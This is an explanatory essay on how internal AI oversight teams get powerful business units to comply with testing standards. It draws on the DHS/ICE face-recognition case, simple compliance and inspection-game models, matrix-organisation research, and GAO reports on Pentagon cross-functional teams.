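# Internal AI oversight across powerful units: can a cross-cutting team make others meet its standards?

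## What is oversight that cuts across units, and when does a unit have reason to comply?

Large organisations divide their work among units, each with its own head, budget and goals. Many also ask a separate team to set rules for all the units. Such teams have long existed for accounting, safety and data security, and since about 2018 many technology companies have added them for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI team decides how staff must test a system before using or releasing it, and checks whether they did. But it rarely has authority over the people who run the tests. They report to managers with their own deadlines, so the team depends on units that could often ignore it. A Pentagon team that Congress ordered in December 2025 to assess AI across the military now faces the same problem, as do the six AI companies that promised internal checks in September 2026.

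The first case is a face-recognition app at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It was subject to a rule from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies run. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum of 3 April, requires agencies to test any "high-impact" AI before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development work must then review. AI is high-impact, roughly, if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had 365 days to document these steps, after which they had to stop using any high-impact AI that fell short.

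Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), one part of the department, began using the app Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025. Officers in the field photograph a face or capture fingerprints, and the app returns possible matches from government records. DHS's 2025 *AI Use Case Inventory* listed the pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the independent review as "in progress". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the department published the inventory in January 2026, which was eight months after officers started using the app. The one-year deadline had not yet passed, but the testing that was supposed to come before deployment was still unfinished.

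ICE had an incentive not to wait for testing. Its officers would have gone without the tool until the tests were done, while much of the benefit would have gone to other people, such as those the app might misidentify. ICE also could not have done all the testing alone, because a sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), owns and operates the matching models.

### The terms

ICE is a *unit*, a part of an organisation with its own head, budget and goals; the Pentagon's word is *component*. A *cross-cutting team* sets or checks standards in units that it does not command. At Homeland Security much of that job belongs to the Chief AI Officer, a post that OMB requires in every agency. The officer keeps track of high-impact systems across the department and oversees compliance, but does not run ICE. (OMB also expects the same officer to promote the adoption of AI, which pulls the other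 way.)

A *cross-functional team* brings people from several units together to work on a shared goal, rather than to oversee those units. For example, an engineer, a lawyer and a designer might build one product together. In the Pentagon, the phrase is also a legal term from a 2016 law. In a *matrix organisation*, people have two bosses. A brake specialist at a carmaker might answer to the head of brake engineering for the quality of the work and to the manager of one car model for the schedule.

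A person's *reporting line* runs to whoever sets their goals, pay and promotion. If the head of a product decides a tester's bonus, the tester reports to that head, whatever the organisation chart looks like. This is why the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that companies manage AI development separately from AI testing.

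*Escalation* means taking a dispute to someone senior to both sides. If Homeland Security's Chief AI Officer and the head of ICE could not agree about Mobile Fortify, they could take the matter to the deputy secretary. A *gate* is a point that work cannot pass without a named person's or body's approval. For example, Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models above certain capability thresholds before their first release. In practice, work may go ahead without that approval. Microsoft tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*.

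The *three lines model* is the standard way to divide these jobs. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditing profession's international body, revised it in 2020 from the older "three lines of defense". In the IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, people in first line roles deliver the product or service and manage the risks that come with it. People in second line roles provide expertise, monitor the first line and challenge it. The third line is *internal audit*, staff who check whether the organisation's controls work and who answer to the board as well as to management. At Homeland Security, ICE's officers and engineers are in the first line, the Chief AI Officer is in the second, and the department's inspector general has a role much like internal audit's.

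The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) stresses that the lines in its three lines model are roles and need not match boxes on an organization chart. One person can hold both first and second line roles, but the IIA is firm that auditors must be independent of management, because they can't judge decisions they helped make. A chief risk officer who reports straight to the board can still be part of management, since setting limits and writing policy are management work. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), an early proposal to bring the model to AI developers, suggests that it could expose risks that nobody in a company currently covers and help the board oversee management. Most AI oversight teams are in the second line. They write the standard and check that others meet it, but they are part of management and usually rank below the executives whose products they review.

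### Why units resist

The most direct reason is that managers reward output. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reports that Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, among other things. In the article, Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said of product managers and engineers that privacy is "not what they are incentivized to prioritize". He was commenting on a plan to let product teams decide whether most projects needed human review, which had been the default. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that the press had mischaracterised the change and that AI was not making the risk decisions. His objection does not address Krieger's point about incentives.

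People inside the units often feel the conflict themselves. A product manager quoted in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found it "really scary" that colleagues were shipping AI features that nobody could audit. The same manager wanted a promotion but could not get one without shipping, and said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. Product teams planned in cycles of two weeks to three months, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. Product teams tended to repeatedly postpone mitigations that were not among their formal goals. One scientist, brought in to reduce harms before a major launch, was told, "You have 3 months before we ship", and that deadline would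 not change whatever the scientist found. The company had well-defined AI guidelines and release procedures.

Units also know their own systems better than any outsider does. Some product teams in the study made ethics decisions without consulting the ethics staff, reasoning that they themselves had the most expertise. A unit can also use its knowledge to avoid scrutiny. One participant's product teams would not give the ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what customers used, so the staff had to write scripts to scrape the live product. All 26 interviewees were on the overseers' side of these disputes, and a product manager might describe them differently.

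### When the unit has a point

Research in the overseers' own field, responsible AI, has found many problems with its standards. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. But more than 100 found that the guidelines, tools and processes were too abstract to apply to real products. Standard fairness software, for example, mostly fits systems that sort cases into categories, and is of little use to a team judging a chatbot's tone over a long conversation. More than 120 also found that even the people responsible for the work often lacked the training to do it well. The evidence is mainly interviews, with only two controlled experiments, so it is better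 at establishing that these complaints are common than at measuring how often they are correct.

A rule that doesn't suit a unit's work can do damage. One company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues imposed a company-wide blocklist of terms shortly before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. Delay also hurts customers, as well as the unit's bonus pool. Several of the ethics staff acknowledged these harms. One was frustrated that product teams cut corners but still thought product managers should make the final call, because somebody has to weigh the ethics metrics against usefulness and cost.

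OMB lets a Chief AI Officer waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. A unit with a good objection can therefore ask for a waiver, and there is a record if it gets one.

### A compliance condition

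It helps to put these pressures into one expression. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a unit is deciding whether to skip a required test. Skipping it brings a gain, g. There is a chance p that the overseer sees the shortfall. If the overseer sees it, there is a chance q that senior leaders back the overseer against the unit. If they do, the unit pays a cost, L. The expected cost of the shortcut is then p × q × L, and a unit that cares about nothing else will comply when

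p × q × L ≥ g.

Suppose the test would take two weeks, so g = 10 working days. If leaders overrule the unit, it has to withdraw the system, run the test and relaunch, which takes eight weeks, so L = 40 working days. The overseer catches half of all shortfalls, so p = 0.5. If leaders back the overseer four times in five (q = 0.8), the expected delay from skipping the test is 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16 days. That is more than the 10 days saved, so the unit runs the test. If leaders back the overseer only two times in five (q = 0.4), the expected delay drops to 8 days and the unit skips the test, even though the rule, the test and the overseer's diligence are the same.

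An overseer with weak backing can still secure compliance by changing one of the other quantities. Starting from the failing case, each row below changes a single number by just enough:

| What changes | From | To | How an organisation might do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection, p | 0.5 | 0.625 | More audits; direct access to the live system |
| Backing, q | 0.4 | 0.5 | A leader commits in advance to support the overseer |
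| Cost to the unit, L | 40 | 50 | Longer suspension; exposure to a regulator |
| Gain from the shortcut, g | 10 | 8 | A faster test, with tools the central team supplies |

However, p cannot exceed 1, so even an overseer that finds every violation won't get the unit to comply if q × L is less than g. With these numbers, that happens whenever q is below 0.25.

Ahlawat and colleagues describe something similar. Their interviewees had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over getting anyone to fix them. One had built a fairness metric into the software the company used to compare versions of its products, but remarked that "having people take action on it is another" matter. When an executive personally supported the ethics team, product leaders sometimes had to accept mitigations they did not want. That support could disappear quickly, and layoffs affected several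 interviewees. In the model's terms, these teams had raised p, but q remained low and unstable.

The probability of detection, p, is not always high either. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) draws on records that advocacy groups obtained through litigation. ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, but the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory listed only 23 of them. Mackler, an immigration lawyer who argues for tighter controls, reads this and a critical report by the department's inspector general as signs that staff treated testing as a formality alongside deployment. Officials inside the department may have known of all 42 tools, but for anyone relying on the public list, p was zero for nearly half of them.

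The clearest evidence for L concerns regulation. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners frequently cite regulatory risk to win support, and that this works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. The effect is narrow, though, as Ahlawat and colleagues report that concerns rarely got priority if they fell outside existing or likely law and had no bearing on product quality.

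### Inspection games

Game theorists have long studied a closely related problem. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps to legal rules. The inspector wants first to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. Common applications include arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. Inspectors can never check everything, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the strategic use of limited inspections as central to the subject.

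One result bears directly on p. If the two sides choose at the same time, full compliance is usually unstable, because an inspector who was sure that the other side would comply would not bother to look, and the other side could then cheat. Both sides end up randomising, and some violations occur. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) solves a game in which the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer run of periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance, the other party acts legally as long as any inspections remain, even though the schedule is the same one that the inspector would have used without committing. A central AI team could do this with little effort by announcing what share of launches it will audit, choosing them at random and then sticking to it.

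The analogy is weaker for q. Tax inspectors have legal authority, and a taxpayer cannot normally appeal to an executive who shares the taxpayer's sales target. An AI oversight team that finds a violation often has to persuade an executive who shares the violating unit's sales target.

### What the condition omits

Many people comply without calculating whether it is in their interest. At the companies with settled release reviews, teams expected the AI review and thought about harms in advance. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees called it "just another thing that teams have to go through", next to the reviews for privacy, accessibility and security. An engineer who regards shipping an untested system as unprofessional will run the test even when p is zero. Such professional norms may explain more compliance than any threat does, but the condition doesn't include them.

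It also treats each decision as a single encounter, but reviewers and product teams meet again at the next launch. A unit that will need the reviewers' goodwill in three months has a reason to cooperate today. The reviewers also have a reason to give way, and some in the study agreed to spread fixes over several releases instead of insisting on all of them before the first. Repeated dealings can produce trust or a habit of concessions, and it is hard to tell from outside which has developed.

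A unit may also have more than two choices. OMB's memorandum exempts limited pilots from the minimum practices, along with systems that officials decide are not really high-impact. In January 2026 Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be. The deadline passed on 3 April. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that when the department updated its inventory in July, it had generally filled in the missing safeguards for high-impact systems. The rule therefore had an effect, though late. But ICE had moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and removed the entries on its safeguards. CBP had downgraded an identity app for travellers and erased completed entries. Neither agency published its reasons, which may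 have been good. Still, a unit that can change its system's label can escape the rule without breaking it, and then p, q and L hardly matter.

The condition also doesn't measure whether the standard is worth obeying. Suppose the ten-day test prevents an average of only four days' worth of harm. An overseer with strong detection and loyal backing can then meet the condition, but each test will leave the organisation an average of six days worse off. Inspection theorists faced the same problem with false alarms, which *Inspector Leadership* (2009) notes both sides want to avoid. Within an organisation, the mistake probably lowers q, because an executive who has held up a launch for a pointless test will be slower to back the overseer next time.

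## In a matrix organisation, who decides when two bosses disagree?

In the compliance condition, q is the chance that senior leaders back the overseer against a unit. Organisations seldom publish how such disputes end, so matrix organisations, which researchers have studied since the 1960s, are a useful substitute. In them, two managers of similar rank routinely disagree about the same person's work. One usually cares more about technical quality and the other about delivery, much like an AI oversight team and a product group.

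### How a matrix works

Stuckenbruck (1979), in *The Matrix Organization*, traces the form to American aerospace companies in the 1950s and 1960s. They had many projects that were too complex for any single department but too small to justify a full staff, so they kept specialists in permanent departments, or "functions", and lent them to temporary projects. Each specialist then had a *functional manager*, who ran the department, and a *project manager*.

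In the carmaker example, the project manager for the car model decides what the brake specialist has to do, by when and on what budget. The specialist's functional manager, the head of brake engineering, decides how to do it. The two managers then negotiate over who will do the work. Project managers want the strongest engineers, while functional managers often want to move weaker ones onto project budgets.

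Once the specialist is on the project, both managers give instructions, and both may contribute to the specialist's appraisal. But the functional manager normally has more influence over appraisals and promotions, and the specialist will return to that manager's department when the project ends. For these reasons, Stuckenbruck writes, employees usually see the functional manager as the real boss.

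Suppose the project manager wants to sign off the brakes on Friday and the head of brake engineering wants two more weeks of testing. Larson's 2020 textbook *Project Management* lists which decisions each manager makes in a matrix, but the two have to negotiate whether a task is satisfactorily complete. If they can't agree, either can appeal to an executive above them both. But Stuckenbruck warns that a project manager who appeals often may look ineffective to top management. An overseer who escalates every dispute probably runs the same risk.

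Matrix organisations come in three usual forms, which differ in who tends to win these negotiations:

| Form | Who usually prevails | What the project manager does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional (weak) matrix | The functional manager | Draws up schedules and checklists, collects information, chases progress |
| Balanced matrix | Neither; they approve decisions jointly | Sets the plan and the schedule, while functional managers assign staff and choose methods |
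| Project (strong) matrix | The project manager | Controls the scope and has the final say on major decisions |

Stuckenbruck thinks a true balance between project and functional managers is rare. Executives can tilt it by changing how high each manager reports and how visibly they support each one. They can also move project staff into one room, away from their functional managers. Larson has watched many companies start with the functional form, partly because department heads resist giving up authority, and then move towards the project form over several years.

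### The case for two bosses, and the failures

Jay Galbraith, an organisation theorist, set out an early case for the matrix in *Matrix Organization Designs* (1971). He placed it in the middle of a continuum between purely functional and purely project-based organisations, and a company could choose where on that continuum to sit. More broadly, he argued that when work is uncertain and departments depend on one another, senior managers cannot absorb all the information they would need to make each decision.

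Goś (2015), in *The Key Advantages and Disadvantages of Matrix Organizational Structures*, summarises four remedies that Galbraith identified. An organisation can allow slack, such as looser deadlines. It can give each project everything it needs, so that it doesn't depend on shared departments. It can build better information systems for senior managers. Or it can let people in different departments settle matters directly, which a matrix formalises. A complex project with a tight deadline and budget can't use the first two. On this view, the second boss exists so that disagreements surface among people who know the details.

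In their 1977 book *Matrix*, Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence listed nine "pathologies" of matrix organisations. They considered power struggles inevitable because the design deliberately shares power and leaves its limits ambiguous. Another pathology, "decision strangulation", can happen when project managers have to clear every issue with functional managers, or when staff keep referring disputes up both chains of command. Those constant referrals leave executives making decisions that the matrix was supposed to delegate. Davis and Lawrence also noticed that companies adopted the matrix in good times and dropped it in downturns, when top managers wanted tighter control.

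Other companies had rushed to copy aerospace, often without training anyone to work for two bosses. Many ended up with more staff and duplicated procedures. A writer in McKinsey Quarterly wrote that the matrix "often bogs down hopelessly in practice". Goś reports that the matrix had few defenders by the mid-1980s, although companies kept using much the same arrangement under names such as "cross-functional teams". Congress later used that name for the teams it ordered the Pentagon to set up.

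### What researchers measured

*Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix* (Katz and Allen, 1981) provides the most detailed evidence on which boss prevails. Katz and Allen surveyed more than 2,000 engineers and scientists in two government laboratories, three non-profit organisations and five companies, and analysed the 104 project teams in which at least a quarter of the members had two bosses. Members used a seven-point scale to rate which manager dominated in four areas: the details of the work, pay and promotion, the choice of staff, and influence in the wider organisation. Separately, an average of four or five senior managers rated each project's performance on a five-point scale.

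The two managers seldom had equal power. Members of almost 80 per cent of the teams saw their functional manager as having more influence over pay and promotion, while project managers had more control over the details of the work in over half the teams. Katz and Allen describe a "paper matrix", in which executives show two equal bosses on a chart and assume that staff will treat them as equals. They argue that engineers then attend to whichever boss seems to control their careers.

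Projects tended to do better when members saw both managers as influencing pay, except in the government laboratories, where they did better if the project manager controlled it. Projects did best when the project manager had more influence in the wider organisation than the functional manager, and worst when the two had equal influence. Katz and Allen had expected balance to help there too.

Successful projects might make their managers influential, rather than the other way round. Katz and Allen therefore looked separately at projects whose managers had been in place for less than two years, which they thought too short a time to earn influence through the project. These projects had an average performance rating of 3.56 when the project manager dominated, 3.22 when the functional manager did and 3.07 when neither did. This makes reverse causation less likely, but companies may also give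 their most influential managers the most promising projects.

Erik Larson, who wrote the textbook, and David Gobeli surveyed 500 managers with experience of product development for *Matrix Management* (1987). The three forms of matrix were about equally common, but the managers considered the project matrix the most effective. In *Organizing for Product Development Projects* (1988), they compared 540 projects on cost, schedule and technical performance. Balanced and project matrices did about as well as dedicated teams, whose members work only on the project. Purely functional organisations and functional matrices did worse.

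The pair's *Significance of project management structure on development success* (1989) found the same ranking for 546 projects, probably much the same sample, after accounting for other influences on success. The project matrix also did better than the balanced matrix on schedule and the dedicated team on cost.

Other researchers have had trouble finding this pattern. Lechler and Dvir wrote in *An alternative taxonomy of project management structures* that earlier empirical studies had not established a significant relationship between project structure and success. They blamed the studies' categories, which came from theory, and found a relationship when they derived categories from data on actual projects instead.

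Later work has not settled the matter. Goś screened more than 4,500 publications for the 2015 review and used about 100. Few of the publications that list the strengths and weaknesses of the matrix rest on data. Their writers mostly agree that it helps organisations manage complexity and that it breeds conflict, but they disagree about whether it improves decisions and whether it can balance power. Levinthal and Workiewicz (2018), in *When Two Bosses Are Better Than One*, also noted that the empirical findings conflict, and turned to a computer simulation of different organisational forms. The surveys of the 1980s are still among the best direct measurements available of which boss prevails.

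### Formal and real authority

None of these surveys explains why a manager with the right to decide would give way. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a mathematical model to explain this. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In the model, someone with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but will often choose not to if the subordinate knows much more and their goals are not too far apart.

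In the model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss's favourite project would earn her a profit, B. The subordinate's favourite would bring him a private benefit, b, such as better career prospects. If his favourite goes ahead, she can expect only α × B, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her. Similarly, he can expect β × b if her favourite goes ahead, with β also between 0 and 1.

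Each of them then tries to find out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and a higher chance of success takes more effort. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because α × B is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, the boss can expect

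E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e, even though he has no right to decide anything.

His effort also depends on hers. Learning about the projects only helps him when she is uninformed, so the more often she is informed, the less he bothers. To see what this does, suppose that B = 100 and that his costs are such that e = 1 − E. (These numbers are invented.)

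| Boss informed (E) | Subordinate informed (e) | Chance the subordinate's choice goes ahead | Boss's expected profit if α = 0.6 | Boss's expected profit if α = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 65 | 72.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 64% | 58.4 | 77.6 |

When the boss's and subordinate's goals are close (α = 0.9), the boss does better by knowing less, because the subordinate's extra effort more than makes up for her loss of control. Knowing less leaves her worse off when their goals are further apart (α = 0.6). This trade-off between initiative and control is Aghion and Tirole's main result.

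They also identify conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A boss with too many subordinates can't look closely at each one's proposals. If a decision is urgent, she has less time to investigate and is more likely to approve what is proposed. In a matrix, having several bosses could increase or reduce a subordinate's real authority. Conflict between the bosses may make a veto more likely, but a subordinate can sometimes play them off against each other.

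### A veto without the data

Suppose an AI oversight team can veto a launch, but the product unit runs the safety tests and holds the results. The team corresponds to the boss in the model, and E is its chance of learning independently whether the system is safe. If E is low, the unit has most of the real authority over the launch, even though the team has formal authority.

A veto can also make the unit less forthcoming. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who has early information that would make the boss's investigation easier. He shares it only if he expects to do better when she is informed than when she is not (β > e). A unit will keep quiet if, for example, it expects a launch on the oversight team's terms to be worth 30 per cent of a launch on its own terms (β = 0.3) and has an 80 per cent chance of getting its own way if the team stays uninformed (e = 0.8). In the basic model,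 a subordinate who holds the right to decide never loses by sharing. So an advisory team might hear about more problems than a team with a veto, although it could not stop a launch.

A unit with something to hide also has a reason to submit its results late, so that the team has less time to examine them. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modelling it formally, that a boss could treat lateness as a warning sign and look harder.

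They also describe a case in which an uninformed boss keeps some power. If one of the possible projects would do her real harm, and the subordinate can show her evidence she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. The equivalent for an AI team is a rule that missing test results block a launch. This gives the unit a reason to hand over its data, but only if the team can verify what it receives and executives will let it delay a launch over missing results.

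The more direct remedy is to raise E, as the ethics staff did when they scraped a live product. An organisation can make this easier by giving overseers their own access and testers, and some organisations pay safety engineers from a separate budget.

The same reasoning applies to the executive who hears an appeal. That executive has formal authority over both sides but usually knows less about the system than either, and so will tend to defer to the better-informed side, which is normally the unit. If so, q depends partly on evidence. An overseer with its own test results is more likely to notice a shortfall, which raises p, and more likely to convince the executive, which raises q. None of these studies tested this, but it follows fairly directly from the model.

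The analogy is imperfect because the boss in the model shares in the profit from whatever goes ahead, whereas an oversight team may get the blame for a harmful launch and no credit for a good one. Such a team could prefer no launch to one it knows little about, and so block too much instead of approving too much. The unit would then have even more reason to keep the team uninformed.

Nor can we assume that α is close to 1. Vantage Partners' *Lost in the Matrix Organization* reports that only 11 per cent of respondents from highly matrixed organisations said that the objectives and incentives of business units and functions were "completely aligned". This is weak evidence because Vantage Partners is a consultancy, but the figure is low.

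### From project performance to compliance

The matrix surveys measured how well projects went, not whether anyone met a standard. Katz and Allen asked senior managers whether each team was performing above or below expectations. A team that skipped a safety test and delivered on time could have scored well, provided nothing had gone wrong yet. Larson and Gobeli's measure of technical performance is closer to what an overseer cares about, but it still covers one project at a time. Larson cautions in his textbook that most of this research looks at what is best for particular projects, while the organisation has other needs too. These measures might all miss harm to people outside the organisation.

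It's also unclear which of the two bosses an AI oversight team resembles. Like a functional manager, it defends technical standards against deadlines. If that is the right comparison, the surveys seem to favour weak oversight, since projects went better when project managers had more power. But like a project manager, it also pursues a goal that crosses departments and depends on people who answer to someone else. A team that sends out checklists and collects status reports is doing almost exactly what a project manager does in a functional matrix, which was one of the least successful forms. This comparison suggests that overseers need more authority. The surveys can't show which comparison is right, because neither recorded whether any team met a standard.

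Some narrower findings do apply to AI oversight. Two bosses who are equal on a chart are rarely equal in practice, so who a tester actually reports to matters more than the chart. But Katz and Allen assumed that engineers follow the boss who controls their careers, and did not measure whom the engineers obeyed. An oversight team may also be weaker than either boss in a matrix. A functional manager can use the specialists a project needs as leverage, while many oversight teams have nothing the unit wants except approval.

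In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer checking makes the subordinate try less hard. They note that this does not hold in *monitoring* models, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrongdoing, such as cheating on taxes. In those models, closer checking always improves behaviour. The compliance condition is a monitoring model, so it suits a rule like "run this test before release", where an overseer who checks more often should get more compliance.

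Much AI safety work is less clear-cut, because engineers also have to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. The initiative model may suit that work better, and an overseer who routinely overrides the unit could give its engineers less reason to look. An organisation might therefore enforce the listed tests strictly but be lenient with units that report new problems themselves. But a unit could exploit that leniency by presenting a skipped test as a new discovery, so the overseer would still need its own record of which tests the unit had run.

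## What happened when Congress told the Pentagon to use cross-functional teams?

The companies that copied the matrix could drop it when it stopped suiting them, but the Pentagon had less choice. In December 2016 Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2017, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Section 911 ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up cross-functional teams, and it was also the basis for the AI assessment team Congress ordered in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published six reports on section 911 between June 2017 and January 2020. They are an unusually detailed record of a large organisation ordered to work across its own units.

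Congress had tried to fix this problem before. According to GAO's *Defense Management* (2018), members of Congress worried in the early 1980s that the department mainly served the separate services, and that rivalry between them had caused operations to fail. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made clear that the service chiefs were not in the chain of command for operations. It also required officers to have joint experience before promotion to general or admiral, unless the Secretary waived the requirement. Coordination improved among the combatant commands, which run operations. But thirty years later Congress still thought that the military departments and the Secretary's own civilian offices, such as those for acquisition and logistics, often failed to work together on department-wide goals.

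### What section 911 requires

The Secretary had to write an "organizational strategy" that identified critical objectives cutting across the department's units, and then set up teams to pursue them. Each team's leader reports directly to the Secretary and chooses the team's members, but only from people whom the heads of the units recommend. The members must have full-time support and the means to work in one place.

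The Secretary may also delegate to a team any decision-making authority he or she considers appropriate to its objectives. This clause matters most for a team that needs other units to obey it, but the Secretary does not have to use it. A Secretary could satisfy the law with a team that decides for the whole department within its field, or with one that only writes recommendations. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Congress allowed the Secretary to hand over formal authority but did not require it.

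The law also sets requirements for team members and the officials they work with. The Secretary had to issue guidance that told the units supplying members to "respect and respond to" the team's needs and made collaboration an important factor in leaders' performance reviews. Members must faithfully represent their home unit's views while doing their best for the team, so federal law gives them two bosses, as in a matrix organization. Members and all the supervisors above them in their home units had to receive training in teamwork and resolving conflicts. Senior officials whom the President appoints to the Secretary's office had to receive it too, within three months of their appointment, unless the President waived the requirement.

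### GAO's eight practices

GAO based its criteria for assessing these teams on existing research. Its staff searched 19 databases for articles published between January 1990 and September 2017 and found 46 relevant ones. They read the full text of the 17 that reported empirical research. After excluding some and following up references from others, they kept 14.

They added five case studies, three testimonies from a Senate hearing in 2016 and interviews with six experts. One was Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, and another was Christopher Lamb of the National Defense University, a researcher at the Pentagon's own university. Two analysts separately sorted everything that these sources said about effective teams into categories, then settled their differences. They ended up with eight practices:

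| Practice | What GAO looks for |
| --- | --- |
| Open and regular communication | Members share information with one another and with managers, and ask outsiders for feedback |
| Well-defined goals | The team, its leader and senior management share the same clear goals |
| Inclusive team environment | Members trust one another, and each is accountable for the team's work |
| Well-defined structure | The team has its own rules, works in one place and gets training |
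| Autonomy | The team can make decisions independently and quickly |
| Senior management support | Senior managers treat the team as a priority and give it resources and career rewards |
| Committed members | Members bring varied expertise and work towards the team's goals |
| Empowered leader | The leader can make decisions and regularly meets senior managers |

The Pentagon hired the consultancy McKinsey for a study that the law required. In August 2017, McKinsey produced a similar list of seven factors, including delegated authority and a plan for implementation.

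The agreement between the two lists is reassuring, though both drew on similar kinds of sources. GAO's method could identify which features researchers and practitioners associate with good teams, but not how much each one matters. Most of the eight features also concern relations inside the team. Members of a team that writes testing standards could communicate well and trust one another while every unit ignored the standards. Cooperation from outside the team depends mainly on senior support and the team's power to make decisions.

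### Three years of deadlines

By December 2019, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2020), the Pentagon had met seven of the law's ten requirements, five of them late.

| Requirement | Due | Done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission a study of cross-functional teams | 15 March 2017 | 9 June 2017 |
| Send the study to Congress | 15 July 2017 | 28 September 2017 |
| Issue the organisational strategy | 1 September 2017 | 29 October 2019 |
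| Set up teams | 30 September 2017 | 25 August 2017 |
| Issue guidance on teams | 30 September 2017 | 12 December 2019 |
| Report to Congress on how the teams were set up | 23 June 2018 | 21 June 2018 |
| Streamline the Secretary's office | 23 June 2018 | 29 October 2019 |
| Analyse the teams' successes and failures | 25 February 2019 | Not done |
| Train presidential appointees | Within three months of appointment | Not done |
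| Train team members and their supervisors | No date | Not done |

The Pentagon created its first team promptly but was slow to staff it. The Secretary authorised the team in August 2017 to redesign how the department vets its staff, when the department had a large backlog of background investigations. Six months later the team had an interim leader but no named members. The Pentagon disbanded it in January 2019 and gave its work to a new permanent office. By then the Trump administration had proposed moving background checks for the whole executive branch to the Pentagon, so the change arguably gave the work higher standing.

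The strategy took longest. The Chief Management Officer, who ran the department's business operations, was responsible for it, and that officer's staff had a draft by August 2017. But they had not consulted the Secretary or the military departments, and the acting head of the office told GAO that other reforms had a higher priority. The office's leaders received a revised draft as early as August 2018 but did not circulate it within the department for comment until July 2019.

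Staff cut the most practical part of the strategy while preparing it for the Secretary's approval. A January 2019 draft had proposed that the Chief Management Officer write a plan with goals and milestones, and report on progress. One official told GAO that the Secretary and Deputy Secretary had only just taken office, and that staff did not want to commit them to a specific course. The published version listed good practices for organisational change and committed the department to them. GAO called the cut "a disappointing development".

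The Pentagon also fell short on training. In October 2019, 23 of the 36 posts that required it were held by people who had served for more than three months, and none of the 23 had received it. In 2018 the acting head of the responsible office had said that appointees did not need most of the training because they were experts with long leadership experience. That may have been true of some, but at a training session that GAO staff observed, one team member said he did not believe his own supervisors knew what a cross-functional team was.

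Weak monitoring is an unlikely explanation for any of this. GAO checked the same list about every six months and published what it found, so p was close to 1 in the compliance condition. The Pentagon agreed with all 11 recommendations in GAO's first five reports but had fully carried out only four by December 2019. GAO can recommend action but not compel it, and the officials responsible seem to have faced little penalty for being late, so L was close to zero.

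### The spectrum team

Armed forces depend on the electromagnetic spectrum for radio, radar and navigation, and they try to jam each other's signals. In the defence act for fiscal 2019, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a section 911 team to find gaps in its ability to jam signals and defend against jamming. The team was due by 11 November 2018, but the Secretary did not sign its founding memorandum until 2 February 2019, after a long review across the department. Work began in April.

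The team then had no money, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2019). The founding memorandum made the Chief Management Officer responsible for the team's administrative support, including offices and computers. But that officer's staff thought someone else should pay, such as the Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior military officers. The Joint Staff and the team both thought the memorandum required the Chief Management Officer to pay. The team got funds only in late May 2019, more than three months after its creation, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered it. By then most members had been working on the team full time for over a month.

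While waiting for offices, the team worked in Pentagon conference rooms and shared one secure laptop. The offices it eventually got were not secure enough for a third of its planned initiatives. The delay also held up the team's work plan and briefings for senior leaders.

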